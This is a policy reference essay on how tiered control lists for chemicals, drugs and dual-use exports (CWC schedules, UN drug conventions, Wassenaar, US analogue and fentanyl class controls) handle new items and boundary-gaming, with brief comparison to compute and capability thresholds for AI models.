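# How tiered control lists handle new items and deliberate boundary-gaming, and what this implies for AI capability tiers

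## What tiered control lists are for

A control list is an official list of items, such as chemicals, drugs, equipment or computer chips, whose making, holding or trade governments restrict. Each entry may name one item or describe a whole group. Many lists sort their entries into tiers, each with its own duties. A company may need a permit for every transaction involving a top-tier item, but may only have to keep records for one in the bottom tier. Treaties usually call their tiers schedules or tables. More recently, lawmakers and AI companies have applied the same technique to artificial intelligence. Models become subject to extra safety duties once their training has used a certain amount of computation, or once tests show that they have a certain ability.

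### The main systems

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts the membership at 193 states. An annex sorts chemicals into three schedules by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention. The schedules determine which chemicals inspectors verify, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", as the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states. A separate rule about purpose, the general purpose criterion, defines chemical weapons.

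*Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2020) describes how three United Nations drug conventions fit together. The 1961 convention covers drugs whose effects resemble those of cannabis, cocaine or opium. The 1971 convention covers psychotropic substances such as amphetamine-type stimulants, and the 1988 convention adds precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make drugs. The first two have four schedules each and the third has two tables. A schedule's number is not a reliable guide to how strict its controls are. Under the 1971 convention, controls loosen from Schedule I to Schedule IV, but Schedule IV of the 1961 convention lists the most harmful drugs already in its Schedule I.

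Export controls have a less formal basis. In the Australia Group, governments agree informally which chemical and biological exports to license under their own laws. The group dates from 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that precursors and equipment had come from several western states. It has grown from 15 participants to 42 states and the European Union (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Its five common lists sort items by type (precursors, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, plant pathogens) rather than by degree of danger. All participants license exports of 89 precursors, according to the group's *Activities* page.

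The Wassenaar Arrangement plays a similar role for conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. It began operating in 1996, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* profile lists 42 participating states. Its dual-use list has nested tiers, with the Sensitive List a subset of the basic list and the Very Sensitive List a subset of the Sensitive List. Wassenaar decisions are not binding until a state writes them into its own law. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list in September 2026 to match 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks such entries with codes showing their origin, including WS for the Sensitive List and WVS for the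 Very Sensitive List.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry has a five-character number (0A979 is police helmets and shields), a description, the reasons for control and any exceptions. Most products are not on the list and fall into a residual class called EAR99. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* explains that exporters can usually ship these products without a licence, but must still check for embargoed countries, prohibited buyers and prohibited uses.

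AI rules have tiers but mostly no named items. A model's tier depends on a measurement or a test result. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A US executive order, revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which defined levels of capability trigger stronger security and tighter conditions on release. Regulating capability would be more direct, but according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas regulators can act earlier if they use computation.

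### Why sort at all

A control list entry with a name or a number in it lets a chemical company find out whether it is covered before it builds a plant or signs a contract. If a state instead banned supplying anything that will help build a weapon, and left officials and courts to decide case by case what that covers, the company would have little basis for knowing what was banned. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, connects this problem to the European principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and to the American doctrine against laws so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at their meaning.

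This certainty has drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how specific AI regulation should be, finds that precise rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Some regimes ease the problem of outdated rules by publishing their criteria for changing their lists. The Australia Group asks, among other things, whether anyone has used or sought an item for weapons purposes and whether controlling it would be reasonably practical to implement and enforce. Brockmann considers the published criteria useful to outsiders because they give some idea of what the group may add next.

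Tiers also help inspectors and licensing officers decide where to spend their limited time. Chlorine is on none of the CWC's schedules, although armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and such use is still illegal. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, a volume that, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, makes any inspection scheme impossible. Trying to monitor all of it would leave no inspectors for the few sites that handle nerve agents.

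Export licensing also saves effort by reserving case-by-case judgement for the items where a mistake would do the most harm. For the Very Sensitive List, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) recommend a separate decision on each licence. The exporter identifies the goods, the purchaser and the end use, government agencies consult one another, and officials may visit the end user beforehand and check the goods after delivery. For items on the two lower lists, a state may instead issue a general licence that lets exporters ship unlimited quantities to a group of countries, provided they keep records. These are recommendations, and not every participating state follows all of them.

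The third consideration is lawful trade. Nearly everything on these lists has legitimate uses, and for many items those uses are the normal ones. The drug conventions have the stated goals of preventing abuse and keeping drugs available for medicine and science, and a flat ban would defeat the second. Even the CWC's upper schedules include chemicals with important scientific and economic uses, as the OPCW notes in *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. The Wassenaar Arrangement states that it will not impede "bona fide civil transactions", and Australia Group members agree to refuse an export only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion to weapons.

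The governments that run the controls make those promises, and the governments subject to the controls are less convinced. Brockmann describes renewed criticism from developing states, notably through three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, all introduced by China. Governments therefore still disagree about how much legitimate trade the lists obstruct.

### The two errors

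Tiered control lists presuppose that officials can specify what they want to control. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, counts this among the basic assumptions of export control, and debates over dual-use technology have challenged it for decades. Wassenaar's selection criteria include whether an item allows a "clear and objective specification". Danger seldom allows one because it depends on who holds the item and what else they have, so regulators write entries around something they can observe, such as a name, a size or a speed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds in general divide risks at one point, though most risks vary continuously, and that a usable threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what somebody can measure.

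A list can therefore miss a dangerous item, which lawyers call under-inclusiveness, or burden a harmless one, which they call over-inclusiveness. According to Schuett, an under-inclusive rule fails the legal requirement of effectiveness, while an over-inclusive rule fails the requirement of proportionality because it covers cases that don't need regulation.

A hypothetical example shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Suppose a country wants to license exports of cargo drones that armed groups could turn into weapons. Ten models are on the market, with payloads from 1 to 10 kilograms in 1-kilogram steps. Four of them would be useful to an armed group: the models that carry 7, 9 and 10 kilograms, and the one that carries only 4 kilograms but flies very far. The regulator cannot observe usefulness to armed groups, so it sets its threshold by payload, which it can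 read off a data sheet.

| Licence needed from | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 kg | 2 (the 4 and 7 kg models) | 0 |
| 7 kg | 1 (the 4 kg model) | 1 (the 8 kg model) |
| 4 kg | 0 | 3 (the 5, 6 and 8 kg models) |

Moving the line down catches more of the dangerous drones and more of the harmless ones, and no setting eliminates both errors. A better description can catch more dangerous drones without catching more harmless ones. If the entry reads "7 kilograms or more, or very long range", and no harmless model flies that far, it misses nothing and burdens only the 8-kilogram drone. But the entry is longer, the regulator has a second property to test, and exporters have one more thing to argue about. The balance between the errors also shifts over time, even if the rule stays the same. If ordinary farm drones carry 9 kilograms in five years, a line that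 once burdened nobody will catch a large part of agriculture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a compute threshold that rises over the years for a similar reason, so that it continues to affect only a small number of frontier systems.

Where to draw the line depends partly on which mistake people would rather accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes of outside audits of AI companies that some parties will more readily accept "false positives" (heavy audits of low-risk systems) and others "false negatives" (weak audits of dangerous ones). Technical measurement can't settle that choice. Missing a nerve-agent precursor could contribute to a massacre, while controlling one unnecessarily means some paperwork and a delay for a manufacturer, which argues for listing precursors broadly. The choice is harder for a painkiller, because controls can also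 make it harder for patients to get.

### Four behaviours that look alike

The drone example assumes that the ten models stay as they are. Real manufacturers and buyers know where the line is, and some of them change what they make or buy because of it. A dangerous item can end up outside a control list for at least four different reasons, though people who write about these lists often call all of them "loopholes" or "evasion".

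Sometimes an item falls outside a list simply because it is new, and the people who made it may never have looked at the list. According to UNODC, governments adopted the 1971 drug convention because new psychoactive drugs had appeared that the 1961 convention was not written to cover. Export-control officials constantly face a milder version of this problem. Brockmann points out that the technical characteristics that might define an entry for an emerging technology are often still changing, which makes a good entry hard to write.

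Designing a product to fall under lighter controls is ordinary commercial behaviour. Under the US list, national-security and regional-stability controls cover certain shotguns only if the barrel is shorter than 18 inches, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. A manufacturer that fits an 18-inch barrel legally avoids both controls, although crime-control rules still apply. If the short barrel was what made the gun worrying, the rule has worked, because the manufacturer gave it up to avoid the controls. The regulator has a problem only with boundary-gaming, which means designing or choosing an item so that it falls outside an entry or tier while serving much the same purpose as an item inside it.

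Substitution meant to defeat the list is the hostile form of boundary-gaming. A trafficker who can no longer buy a listed precursor looks for an unlisted chemical that leads to the same drug. The buyer wants the result that the list exists to prevent, and the entry's wording is only an obstacle. The 1988 convention accounts for this by requiring the International Narcotics Control Board, when it assesses a chemical for listing, to consider how easily other substances could replace it in both lawful industry and illicit manufacture. Such substitution may comply with every entry on the list and still be a crime if the law also contains a rule about purpose.

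In a plain violation, such as smuggling or exporting with a forged licence, someone moves an item that the list already covers. The largest case that Wasil and colleagues describe is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people while the Soviet Union belonged to the treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty had no means of verification, and defectors exposed the programme. Better drafting of what the treaty prohibited would not have stopped it. The remedies for such violations are inspections, intelligence and penalties.

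A licensing officer who meets an unlisted product with a dangerous use may be unable to tell whether it is a case of innovation, design to a line or hostile substitution, because these differ mainly in what the maker or buyer intended. The same item can also move from one category to another, as when a trafficker adopts a compound that a chemist made for legitimate reasons. But each behaviour has a different remedy. Faster amendment of the list helps with innovation, a better-chosen measure helps with design to a line, and a rule about purpose helps with substitution. This reference covers these three behaviours but not smuggling or false declaration.

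## How an item is placed in a tier and what follows

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states decide which chemicals go in each of the three schedules. The OPCW publishes the guidelines for that decision in the Annex on Chemicals. The guidelines list criteria that states must consider, but they don't weight the criteria or set how many a chemical has to meet.

### The criteria for the three schedules

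For Schedule 1, states consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, and whether it has little or no lawful use. They also consider whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the convention, which it can do in any of three ways:

- Its structure is closely related to that of a toxic chemical already in Schedule 1, and it has, or "can be expected to have", comparable properties.
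- It is lethal or incapacitating and has other properties that would enable someone to use it as a weapon.
- It can serve as a precursor in the final single technological stage of making a toxic chemical in Schedule 1.

Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a "significant" risk. Its toxicity criterion is almost the same as Schedule 1's, except that the chemical's properties "could" enable its use as a weapon. A precursor can qualify if it takes part in one of the reactions at the final stage of forming a Schedule 1 chemical or a toxic chemical in part A of Schedule 2, or if it is otherwise important in producing them. States also consider whether industry makes the chemical in large commercial quantities, which should not be true of a Schedule 2 chemical. The criteria do not include history of use.

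For Schedule 3, states again consider whether anyone has produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. The chemical's properties need only be ones that "might" enable such use. A precursor can be one step further from the weapon, because it counts if it is important in making the precursors in part B of Schedule 2. The last criterion is that industry may produce the chemical in large commercial quantities.

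The guidelines combine hazard, closeness to a finished weapon, history and lawful use. A record of military use can point to either Schedule 1 or Schedule 3, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether industry needs the chemical. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) list it in Schedule 3 along with hydrogen cyanide. Its placement reflects its industrial use and is a poor guide to how poisonous it is.

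Commercial volume probably affects a chemical's placement more than the wording on hazard does, because nobody can measure the difference between properties that "could" and properties that "might" enable a weapon. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), an OPCW background paper for diplomats, summarizes Schedules 2 and 3 by how much legitimate use the chemicals have and whether industry makes them in large commercial quantities.

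### What each schedule requires

Once a chemical is in a schedule, that schedule's duties apply without further negotiation. When states added chemicals to Schedule 1 in a change that took effect in 2020, the OPCW (2020) referred members to the existing declaration rules for that schedule. The table lists the main ones, from the Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, with quantities per year.

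| Class | A site must declare above | Routine inspection above | Notice and maximum length | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | Depends on the facility's agreement | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours' notice, 96 hours on site | Banned |
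| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours on site | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes at one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes on either measure | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours on site | No rule in the annex |

Schedule 1 comes close to a ban. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (protective work includes testing gas masks and antidotes). The whole country may not have more than 1 tonne at any time or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. Most production must take place at one small government-approved facility with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres. The annex also allows one other site for protective work and others for research and medicine, each limited to 10 kilograms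 a year. Both states must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

Schedule 2 controls apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemicals, while Schedule 3 controls apply only to plants that produce them. A Schedule 2 site must keep declaring if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so a company can't leave the system by pausing production for one year. By September 2025, the trade ban affected few countries, since only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention, according to the OPCW.

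Whether a site reaches a threshold depends on the combined output of its plants. In a UK government example, three plants on one site make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and all three must declare because the site's total is 40 tonnes. Mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical are generally exempt. For Schedule 2, the UK sets the cut-off at 1 per cent for the toxic chemicals and 30 per cent for the precursors.

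All of this depends on states reporting what their industries do, and some report late. According to the OPCW (2025), 83 states declared their 2024 activities between January and May 2025, and 69 of them met the deadline for at least part of the declaration.

### Declaring chemicals that are on no schedule

The last row of the table covers what the convention calls "other chemical production facilities". These plants make discrete organic chemicals, which include nearly every carbon compound except carbon's oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The chemicals are on no schedule and may be harmless, but the plants are relevant because of what the UK government (2016) called their "versatile production capabilities". Equipment that makes one complex organic chemical may be able to make another. Smaller plants are also covered if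 they work with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which have a lower threshold.

The class therefore extends the system from listed chemicals to the ability to make them. Inspectors visit such a plant mainly to confirm that it is not producing anything in Schedule 1, and they learn little about what it does produce. The site reports its main activities, roughly how many plants it has and a broad range for its output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but it doesn't have to name the chemicals. Small-scale production of an unlisted chemical falls below the thresholds, so only the convention's rule about purpose applies to it.

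In Britain this residual class is now much larger than the schedules. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records 66 organisations that declared unlisted organic chemicals in 2025, compared with nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3. The OPCW has carried out 93 inspections in this class since 1997, more than in the three schedules combined. Declarers in the class are still inspected at a lower rate than those under Schedule 2. Over the whole period, the report's figures work out at about one inspection for every 33 annual declarations in the unlisted class, compared with one for every seven under Schedule 2.

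Any one site is even less likely to be inspected in a larger country, because the Verification Annex caps the yearly number of inspections a country can receive at its Schedule 3 sites and other facilities combined. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive eight inspections, while one with 340 sites and one with 2,000 can each receive 20. The OPCW's budget also limits inspections. It planned for 210 industry inspections worldwide in 2026 and 241 in 2027, according to the Indian delegation's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), which urged the organisation to keep to the higher figure, its usual number before the pandemic.

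### How the drug conventions place a substance

The three UN drug conventions use different tests, and they separate the scientific assessment from the vote. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee of independent experts assesses substances under the 1961 and 1971 conventions, and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) assesses precursors under the 1988 convention. In each case, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, then votes.

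Under the 1961 convention, according to UNODC, the WHO recommends a substance for Schedule I or II if its liability to abuse and its ill effects are similar to those of the drugs already there, or if it can be converted into such a drug. The CWC also uses similarity as a criterion for its Schedule 1, but it compares chemical structure instead of effects. Schedule III of the 1961 convention is for medical preparations that people are unlikely to abuse, and Schedule IV is for especially harmful drugs with little medical use.

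Under Article 2 of the 1971 convention, the WHO assesses whether a substance can produce dependence and also stimulate or depress the central nervous system in ways that disturb perception, mood, thinking or behaviour. A substance can instead meet the test by causing abuse and ill effects similar to those of one already listed. In both cases there must also be enough evidence that people are abusing it, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem. The schedule then depends on how serious the threat is and how useful the substance is in medicine. The difference between schedules can be small. UNODC's chart describes Schedules III and IV in identical words, although its text calls the threat from Schedule IV substances minor.

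For precursors, the INCB has to find that traffickers frequently use the chemical to make illicit drugs, and that the resulting production causes problems serious enough to warrant international action. It also weighs how extensive and varied the chemical's lawful uses are. The convention has the same test for both of its tables, so the INCB helps the Commission choose between them by assessing how a listing in each would affect lawful trade and illicit manufacture. Because it requires frequent use, this is the most backward-looking of the three tests, and it is hard to satisfy for a precursor that traffickers have only just adopted. Traffickers exploit this weakness by using designer precursors.

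The Commission's freedom to depart from the experts also varies. Under the 1961 convention it can only accept or reject what the WHO recommends. Under the 1971 convention it may refuse to list a substance or choose a different schedule for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons, but it must accept the WHO's medical and scientific findings. Under the 1988 convention it must likewise accept the INCB's scientific findings. The majority needed for a listing varies too. The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of those voting yes or no, while the other two require 36 votes in favour. A vote of 20 in favour and 15 against, with 18 abstentions, would therefore pass a listing only under the 1961 convention.

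Duties again depend on the tier. Under the 1971 convention, only people with specific authorisation can get Schedule I substances, and only for scientific and very limited medical purposes. Patients can get substances in the other three schedules on prescription. Record-keeping requirements decrease from schedule to schedule, and for Schedule IV only manufacturers, importers and exporters have to record their yearly totals.

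### An unnamed chemical under the CWC criteria

Suppose a company develops a chemical, X, for an industrial coating, and one plant makes 40 tonnes of it a year. Animal tests show that X is highly toxic. Its structure somewhat resembles that of chemicals in Schedule 1, but no entry covers it. Nobody has used or made it as a weapon, it is not a precursor for any scheduled chemical, and nobody has studied how it behaves outside the factory.

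Several of the Schedule 1 criteria are easy to apply. X has no history as a weapon, is not a precursor, and has a real commercial use, all of which count against listing it there. The structural criterion is harder to apply because the guidelines don't define how close "closely related" is, and "can be expected to have" comparable properties allows states to rely on a prediction where they have no test results. The animal tests don't settle the toxicity criterion either, because X must also have "other properties" that would make it usable as a weapon. The guidelines don't specify those properties, and nobody has the data for X.

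For Schedule 2, X needs only properties that "could" enable its use as a weapon, which is easier to argue on thin evidence. But states must also decide whether 40 tonnes is a large commercial quantity, and the guidelines give no figure. The 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3 declarations determines which sites must report and was not written to define "large". Schedule 2 is probably the best fit, but a government worried about the resemblance could make a reasonable case for Schedule 1, and one with a coatings industry to protect could make a case for Schedule 3.

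A great deal hangs on this choice for the company:

- In Schedule 1, the product is finished, because industrial coatings are not a permitted purpose and 40 tonnes is 40 times the national limit.
- In Schedule 2, the plant can continue, but it has to file declarations, accept inspections of up to four days and sell only within member states.
- In Schedule 3, it has to declare its output but is too small for routine inspection.
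- If X stays unlisted, the site has to declare it only if X contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, or if the site's total output of unlisted organic chemicals exceeds 200 tonnes.

X's placement could also change with demand, even if X itself stayed the same. If the coating became popular and output of X rose to 40,000 tonnes a year, Schedule 3 would be the obvious place for X. If a safer product replaced the coating and left X with little or no lawful use, the case for Schedule 1 would be much stronger.

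A chemical newer than X would be even harder to place. It would have no history of use unless someone had created it as a weapon. It would also have little or no commercial use, only because nobody had started selling it, and on that criterion it would look like a nerve agent. States would have to judge from its predicted toxicity, its structural resemblance and the developer's account of its purpose. The OPCW's industry declarations would help little because plants that make unlisted chemicals don't have to name them.

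The 1961 and 1971 drug conventions have the same difficulty with new substances, but they require governments to consider whether to control certain substances provisionally while evidence is gathered and before the Commission decides. The conventions also establish whose scientific assessment counts. No expert body's findings bind the members of the CWC in that way, so a dispute over what X can do may be hard to separate from a dispute over how tightly to control it.

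## How entries are worded: single items, families and class-wide bans

The coating chemical X was hard to classify because no entry covered it. Whether a list covers a new item depends on the wording of its entries, and drafters have four main options. They can name a single item, describe a family by the parts that can vary, cover whatever is "substantially similar" to a listed item, or ban everything with a given effect and then write exemptions. Drug law uses all four, so it provides most of the evidence on how they work.

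### Four kinds of entry

A named entry covers one item and its trivial variations. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) temporarily places three related opioids in Schedule I, the strictest American tier. Each entry also covers the drug's salts and isomers (versions with the same atoms arranged differently), and it applies whichever convention a chemist uses to number the atoms. A seller can't avoid the ban by renaming the drug or turning it into a salt. But a different molecule with the same effect isn't covered, so governments that list drugs by name have to keep adding entries. Louisiana's health department, for example, used an emergency rule to add six synthetic opioids to the state's list, according to KEDM's *LDH adds six synthetic opioids to Schedule I controlled substances list* (2026).

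A family entry describes a common core and what can be attached to it at each variable position. Some entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list these attachments in brackets. Under the OPCW annex, every possible combination counts as listed unless the schedule explicitly exempts it, even if no one has ever made the chemical.

Each variable part multiplies the number of chemicals such an entry covers. If an entry has four variable parts with ten options each, and any option can go with any other, it covers 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 chemicals. If chemists have made only 50 of them, a list of those 50 names would miss the other 9,950. A fifth variable part with ten options would bring the total to 100,000. But a family can still leave out related chemicals. If each of the four parts has an eleventh option that the drafters left out, 14,641 combinations are possible, and the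 entry does not cover the 4,641 that use at least one omitted option. Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* recounts how members of the convention also used families when they added nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

An analogue rule covers no fixed set of substances. The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it passes two tests. First, its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Second, its effect on the central nervous system must be substantially similar to or greater than such a drug's, or the seller must claim or intend that it is.

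The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance, regardless of its chemical structure, that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition fits coffee and beer, so Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under older law. The Act mainly criminalises making, supplying and trading these substances, and simple possession is legal outside prisons. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes a 2019 US bill that would have treated opioids in a similar way. The bill would have put in Schedule I a whole class, including morphine, defined by the molecular reactions that produce opioids' effects.

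Drafters can also combine these approaches. In 2012 Congress listed synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the main active ingredient of marijuana. To be covered, a substance must both belong to one of five structural groups and act on a particular receptor in the body.

| Kind of entry | What decides whether it covers a new item | When a maker can know |
|---|---|---|
| Named item | The item's identity | Before making it |
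| Family | Its structure, compared with a fixed description | Before making it |
| Analogue rule | Similarity in structure and in actual or intended effect | In a close case, only after a verdict |
| Effect ban | Its effect on people, and the exemptions | After someone has tested it or can predict the effect |

### The analogue rule in court

The prosecution of Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie illustrates the case for an analogue rule. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2024) describes how their company, Zencense, sold a smokable product called spice. It labelled the packets as potpourri and "not for human consumption", but sold them through smoke shops at about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri. Each time the government listed the synthetic cannabinoid in the product, the company switched to another. In July 2012, federal agents seized a batch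 containing the cannabinoid XLR-11, which a law made up only of named entries would not have covered, because XLR-11 was not added to Schedule I until May 2013.

A jury convicted both men under the Analogue Act, and the trial court sentenced each to 20 years in prison. In December 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the drug-trafficking convictions but reversed 11 other counts and sent the case back for resentencing.

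Galecki and Ritchie had argued that "substantially similar" is too vague for a criminal law. The appeals court disagreed. It read the phrase as requiring that two chemicals share most of their atoms and bonds in the same arrangement, and noted that prosecutors must also prove similar effects. The Department of Justice says appeals courts have uniformly rejected the vagueness argument, including at least seven besides this one. One of those, the Second Circuit, rejected it again in 2020 (*United States v. Requena*, Justia).

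Defence lawyers reply that the courts agree on the result but not on the test. *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' summary of its brief, says that appeals courts use markedly different tests of structural similarity because scientists have not agreed on one. The American Chemical Society had told Congress in the 1980s that the term was meaningful to scientists. The defence argument has succeeded at least once. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) cites a case in which a court found "substantially similar" unconstitutionally vague as applied to the defendants, because scientists had reached no consensus on whether their substance resembled a controlled one. A seller therefore has a better defence the further the substance is from the listed drug.

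The Supreme Court has relied on the defendant's state of mind to limit the problem. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", recreational drugs that he compared to cocaine, with labels denying that they contained listed drugs or their analogues. In its 2015 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or the features that make it an analogue. The Court vacated the judgment against McFadden because the jury instructions had left this out, and it said that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the result, doubted that knowing what a drug is tells anyone its legal status. As an example, he named two cough suppressants that people also take recreationally and asked readers which one was controlled.

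These cases are expensive to bring. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) reports that each jury has to evaluate the chemistry afresh and that the results are inconsistent, so the same substance can be an analogue in one trial and not in the next. The rule is also of little use to anyone who needs an answer before a sale or shipment, such as a port official, because a jury decides the question only at trial.

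### From named fentanyls to a whole class

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. US law puts it in Schedule II because it has medical uses. Chemists can modify it in many ways, and by the mid-2010s traffickers were producing new versions faster than the DEA could list them. In February 2018 the agency issued a temporary order placing in Schedule I every otherwise unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the DEA modeled this definition on a British one from 1986. The class has thousands of possible members, most of which nobody has tested.

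US officials disagreed about this wording. DEA officials wanted a definition based on structure alone because it makes clear at once whether a new substance is covered. If the definition also required a drug-like effect, a substance's status would be uncertain until a laboratory tested it. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) saw an advantage in including effect, because the class would then contain fewer substances that the government would later have to remove from control.

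The DEA could not make the order permanent by itself. Permanent listing requires HHS to assess a substance against eight factors, including its pharmacology and its record of abuse, and HHS was not certain that anyone could do this for thousands of substances at once. Congress extended the order ten times, then made the controls permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act, which needed no such assessment. The Act allows the attorney general to publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it is missing from that list. The CWC's rule on combinations has the same result.

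China took a similar step in May 2019, after years of American pressure. Until then, Chinese manufacturers had exported variants that were technically legal at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019). US officials told the GAO that China's definition was slightly broader than the American one and included some precursors. China added a group control on synthetic cannabinoids in 2021.

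China followed the same sequence with nitazenes, another group of powerful synthetic opioids. It listed certain nitazenes by name in July 2024, officials then found people abusing substitutes, and a control on the whole group took effect in July 2025. China Services Info's *China clamps down on nitazene related substances* attributes the group-wide control to those substitutes.

### Whether class controls reduced new variants

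The main American evidence is a before-and-after count by the GAO, based on reports from forensic laboratories that identify drugs police have seized or bought undercover. Reports of fentanyl analogues not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, a drop of 89 per cent. DEA officials credited the class order, along with the naming of some analogues and China's controls. Senator Cassidy's office (2025) argued for making the class permanent, citing the DEA's view that the order deterred new variants.

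Most of that drop may have little to do with deterrence. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, which took them out of the later count. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, only 17 per cent fewer than in the earlier period, assuming that the earlier figure included them. The class order may still have discouraged chemists from inventing further variants, but we can't separate that effect from the effect of naming the 11 from these counts alone. The GAO did not try to establish the cause because it had only two years of data after the order and too many other things had changed.

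Court records add little evidence about whether the class order worked. By December 2020 federal prosecutors had brought eight cases under it. The Congressional Research Service found two people sentenced for trafficking substances in the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. So few cases could mean that the order worked as a deterrent or that it was hardly needed. Later figures don't distinguish members of the class from analogues that have their own entries. Sentences for all fentanyl analogues rose from 126 in 2019 to 348 in 2024, but sentences for fentanyl rose faster, from 895 to 3,639.

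Opponents of class control cite overdose deaths. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that more than 93,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2020, although the class order had been in force since 2018. This is good evidence that the order did not end the overdose crisis, but weak evidence about the order's effect on new variants, because fentanyl itself was in Schedule II throughout.

### Whether the market moved elsewhere

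In China's case the supply route changed. The GAO counted seizures of fentanyl and its analogues at US ports of entry, by the country they came from:

| Source country | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2020, to July |
|---|---|---|
| China | 352 | 10 |
| Mexico | 220 | 669 |

Seizures from the two countries together rose from 572 to 679, even though the later period was two months shorter. Criminal groups were importing more precursors into Mexico and making fentanyl there. But the GAO could not say how much of the change was due to China's law. Seizures from China had been falling for 16 months before the law took effect, perhaps because manufacturers expected it or American inspectors had become better at detection. The customs data put fentanyl and its analogues in one category, so they can't show what happened to the new variants the law targeted. Seizure counts also leave out the size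 of each seizure and what inspectors missed.

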